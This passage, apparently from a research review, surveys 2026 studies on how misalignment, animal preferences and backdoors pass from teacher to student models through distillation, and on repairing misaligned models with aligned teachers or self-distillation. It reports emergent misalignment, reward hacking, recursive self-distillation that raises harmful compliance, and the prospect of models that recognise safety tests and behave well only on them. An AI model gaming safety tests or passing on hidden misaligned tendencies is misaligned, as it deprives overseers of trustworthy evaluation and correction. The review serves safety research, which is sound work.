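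Its weakness is that the best prompt was almost the same as the one that gave the teacher its preference. A developer who suspects an unknown form of misalignment doesn't have such a prompt, and a general warning about bad aims may work no better than "You love animals" did for the owl preference. A method such as Hu and colleagues' SALVE could in principle recover a suitable prompt from the teacher's data, but it is less reliable when the trait didn't come from a prompt, as with misalignment from reinforcement learning.

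### How much the animal test shows

An animal preference is a poor stand-in for misalignment because it shows up when the model is asked directly, and the model has no incentive to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that part of what is transferred may be only a greater readiness to produce the word "owl", without any preference for owls. A tendency to deceive or seek power would presumably affect many more of a model's computations, and could respond differently to repetition.

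They made this choice because the teachers they had fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples had lost too much mathematical ability to pass on much of it. Such fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

The test also differs from Greenblatt's main example because Qwen and Llama don't share starting weights. The preference therefore probably passed through faint hints in the meaning of the text, as in Phantom Transfer. Repetition may work less well when student and teacher share a base model, which gives the preference a more direct route.

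Another difference is that the skill and the trait came mostly from separate parts of the data, so a developer could have dropped the Alpaca replies and kept the mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues don't expect the artificial mixture to change their main findings, but they didn't test a case where the same answers carried both the skill and a strong trait.

### Misalignment passes on even when the student does the writing

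Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used teachers that were actually misaligned, though crudely. They fine-tuned each teacher on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice or misleading summaries of texts about sport. The student started from the same model as the teacher, before the harmful fine-tuning, and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics.

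For sequence and logit distillation, the teacher answered these prompts and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash removed any bad answers. For on-policy distillation, the teacher supplied only its probability for each token that the student had chosen. The share of misaligned answers in later tests, averaged over all the kinds of teacher, was:

| Model | Teacher | Sequence distillation | Logit distillation | On-policy distillation |
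|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on as much misalignment as logit distillation, although the student never trained on text written by the teacher. To test whether the teacher's feedback was encouraging occasional bad answers from the student, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of the student's answers. This changed the final misalignment rate by less than one percentage point in all three models. Fu and colleagues had found the same for backdoors. Misalignment evidently passes to the student through the teacher's scores for acceptable answers.

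Some of the transfer from the teacher's own text may have been less hidden, because the filter accepted answers with an alignment score of 60 or more out of 100, and an answer that scores 65 is probably not very good advice. But this can't explain the mathematics result, because that data contained nothing the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues used 2,000 mathematics problems with the correct textbook solutions and took only the probabilities from a misaligned Llama teacher. Of the student's answers to unrelated questions, 21.8% were misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the unaltered model.

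Training on mathematics still passed on much less misalignment than training on general prompts. Depending on the method, students trained on mathematics gave misaligned answers 24.5% to 31.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% to 71.5% for those trained on general prompts, even though there were more than six times as many mathematics answers. This supports Greenblatt's idea that the choice of tasks matters. It also suggests that choosing narrow technical tasks won't be enough, since the students trained on mathematics were still about four times as likely as the original model to give a misaligned answer.

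The kind of misalignment the student learned depended mainly on the teacher. In one test, a teacher that had learned to give bad medical tutoring scored answers from a different misaligned model, which summarised texts about sport badly. The student developed nearly the same pattern of faults as when the medical teacher's own answers were used. So a developer can't expect to remove a misaligned teacher's influence by having it score text it didn't write.

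Askin and colleagues also cite earlier work on reward hacking, the example Greenblatt uses. In that work, filtering out episodes of reward hacking in a production training pipeline did not remove the misalignment that followed. This doesn't rule out Greenblatt's proposal, which includes choosing new tasks and changing the teacher's behaviour on them first, but it suggests that filtering alone may not be enough.

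*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that on-policy distillation also passes on a preference for an animal when teacher and student share a base model, after only about 5,000 answers from the student. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through the scores a judge model gives in reinforcement learning, even when the student sees none of the judge's text or probabilities. A developer who uses a suspect model only to score another model's work may therefore pass on the suspect model's tendencies.

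Later safety training may not undo the effect. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student of a teacher that was more willing to accept harm was still less inclined to avoid harm than a student of the ordinary teacher, even after both students had the same alignment training. Common safety tests would have shown little difference between the teachers. In one pair of Qwen3-32B teachers, the altered version's harm-avoidance score was about half that of the original (0.25 against 0.51), but its score on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, was almost the same (0.055 against 0.045).

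### Repair by an aligned teacher

Distillation worked far better in the opposite direction, when Askin and colleagues used the original, aligned model to teach misaligned students. Logit distillation on the general prompts cut the share of misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen. Even when the training text was the same harmful answers that had caused the misalignment, the share fell to 3.3% in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen, because the students were matching the aligned teacher's probabilities rather than the text itself.

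Askin and colleagues suggest that alignment was easier to restore than to remove because the models had been through extensive safety training before the brief harmful fine-tuning. If so, the result may not apply to a model that became misaligned over a long period of reinforcement learning. The repair also depends on having an aligned teacher. In Greenblatt's scenario, the only aligned model is the weaker one, and training the capable model to match it could remove the new skills along with the bad tendencies. Askin and colleagues did not measure whether their repaired students kept anything useful from the harmful fine-tuning, which wasn't meant to teach them a skill.

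### Self-distillation as a repair

A developer without an aligned teacher might try self-distillation, in which the misaligned model trains on answers it wrote itself. The developer can alter how the model samples these answers, for example by allowing only the most probable tokens at each step. Training on the answers then makes the excluded tokens rarer. If the bad behaviour depends on improbable tokens, it should become rarer too.

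A 2026 student project for a university course tried this on a Qwen2.5-14B model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The work is unreviewed and used one training run per condition. After ten rounds, the share of misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%. In a version of the model with milder misalignment, it fell from 10.2% to 5.8%, and to 0.5% when the students multiplied the learned correction by 20 at test time. In a more severely misaligned version, it rose from 15.2% to 19.0%.

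The students' explanation is that severe misalignment makes the bad tokens probable enough to survive the sampling limit, so the model trains on them. To check this, they measured the total probability each version gave to the names of dictators when choosing guests for a dinner party. It was 0.23% in the mild version and 1.58% in the severe one, where some dictators had become more probable than some of the harmless guests.

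The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Each rate comes from 400 answers to only eight questions, so changes of about four points could be chance. The reduction to 0.5% is too large to be chance, but it depended on the factor of 20. A developer would also need to know in advance whether a model's misalignment was mild, since the same treatment might make a severe case worse.

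Mild misalignment that comes from brief training on bad examples seems easy to reverse with almost any sensible data. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), four kinds of ordinary further fine-tuning, including training on MMLU questions, reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original models' 0.03. Self-distillation was considerably less effective than this fine-tuning in most of the student project's tests.

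Repeated self-distillation can create misalignment. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) started with models that refused most harmful requests and trained them repeatedly on their own answers, with a fixed harmless phrase as feedback. With the word "Excellent", compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. In the on-policy version, Qwen's compliance reached 73% with the phrase "I like Owls". This procedure differs from the student project's and deliberately used harmful requests, but it shows that a model can start complying with more harmful requests without a bad teacher or bad feedback.

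### No reported use by a developer

No developer seems to have published a research paper on distilling one of its own models to remove misalignment, though some may have tried it without publishing the results. Prasanna and colleagues describe distillation for safety as something that researchers have proposed and tested in experiments. They add that testing the idea properly would require a model that recognises safety tests and deliberately behaves well on them, and that researchers don't yet have one that does so reliably.
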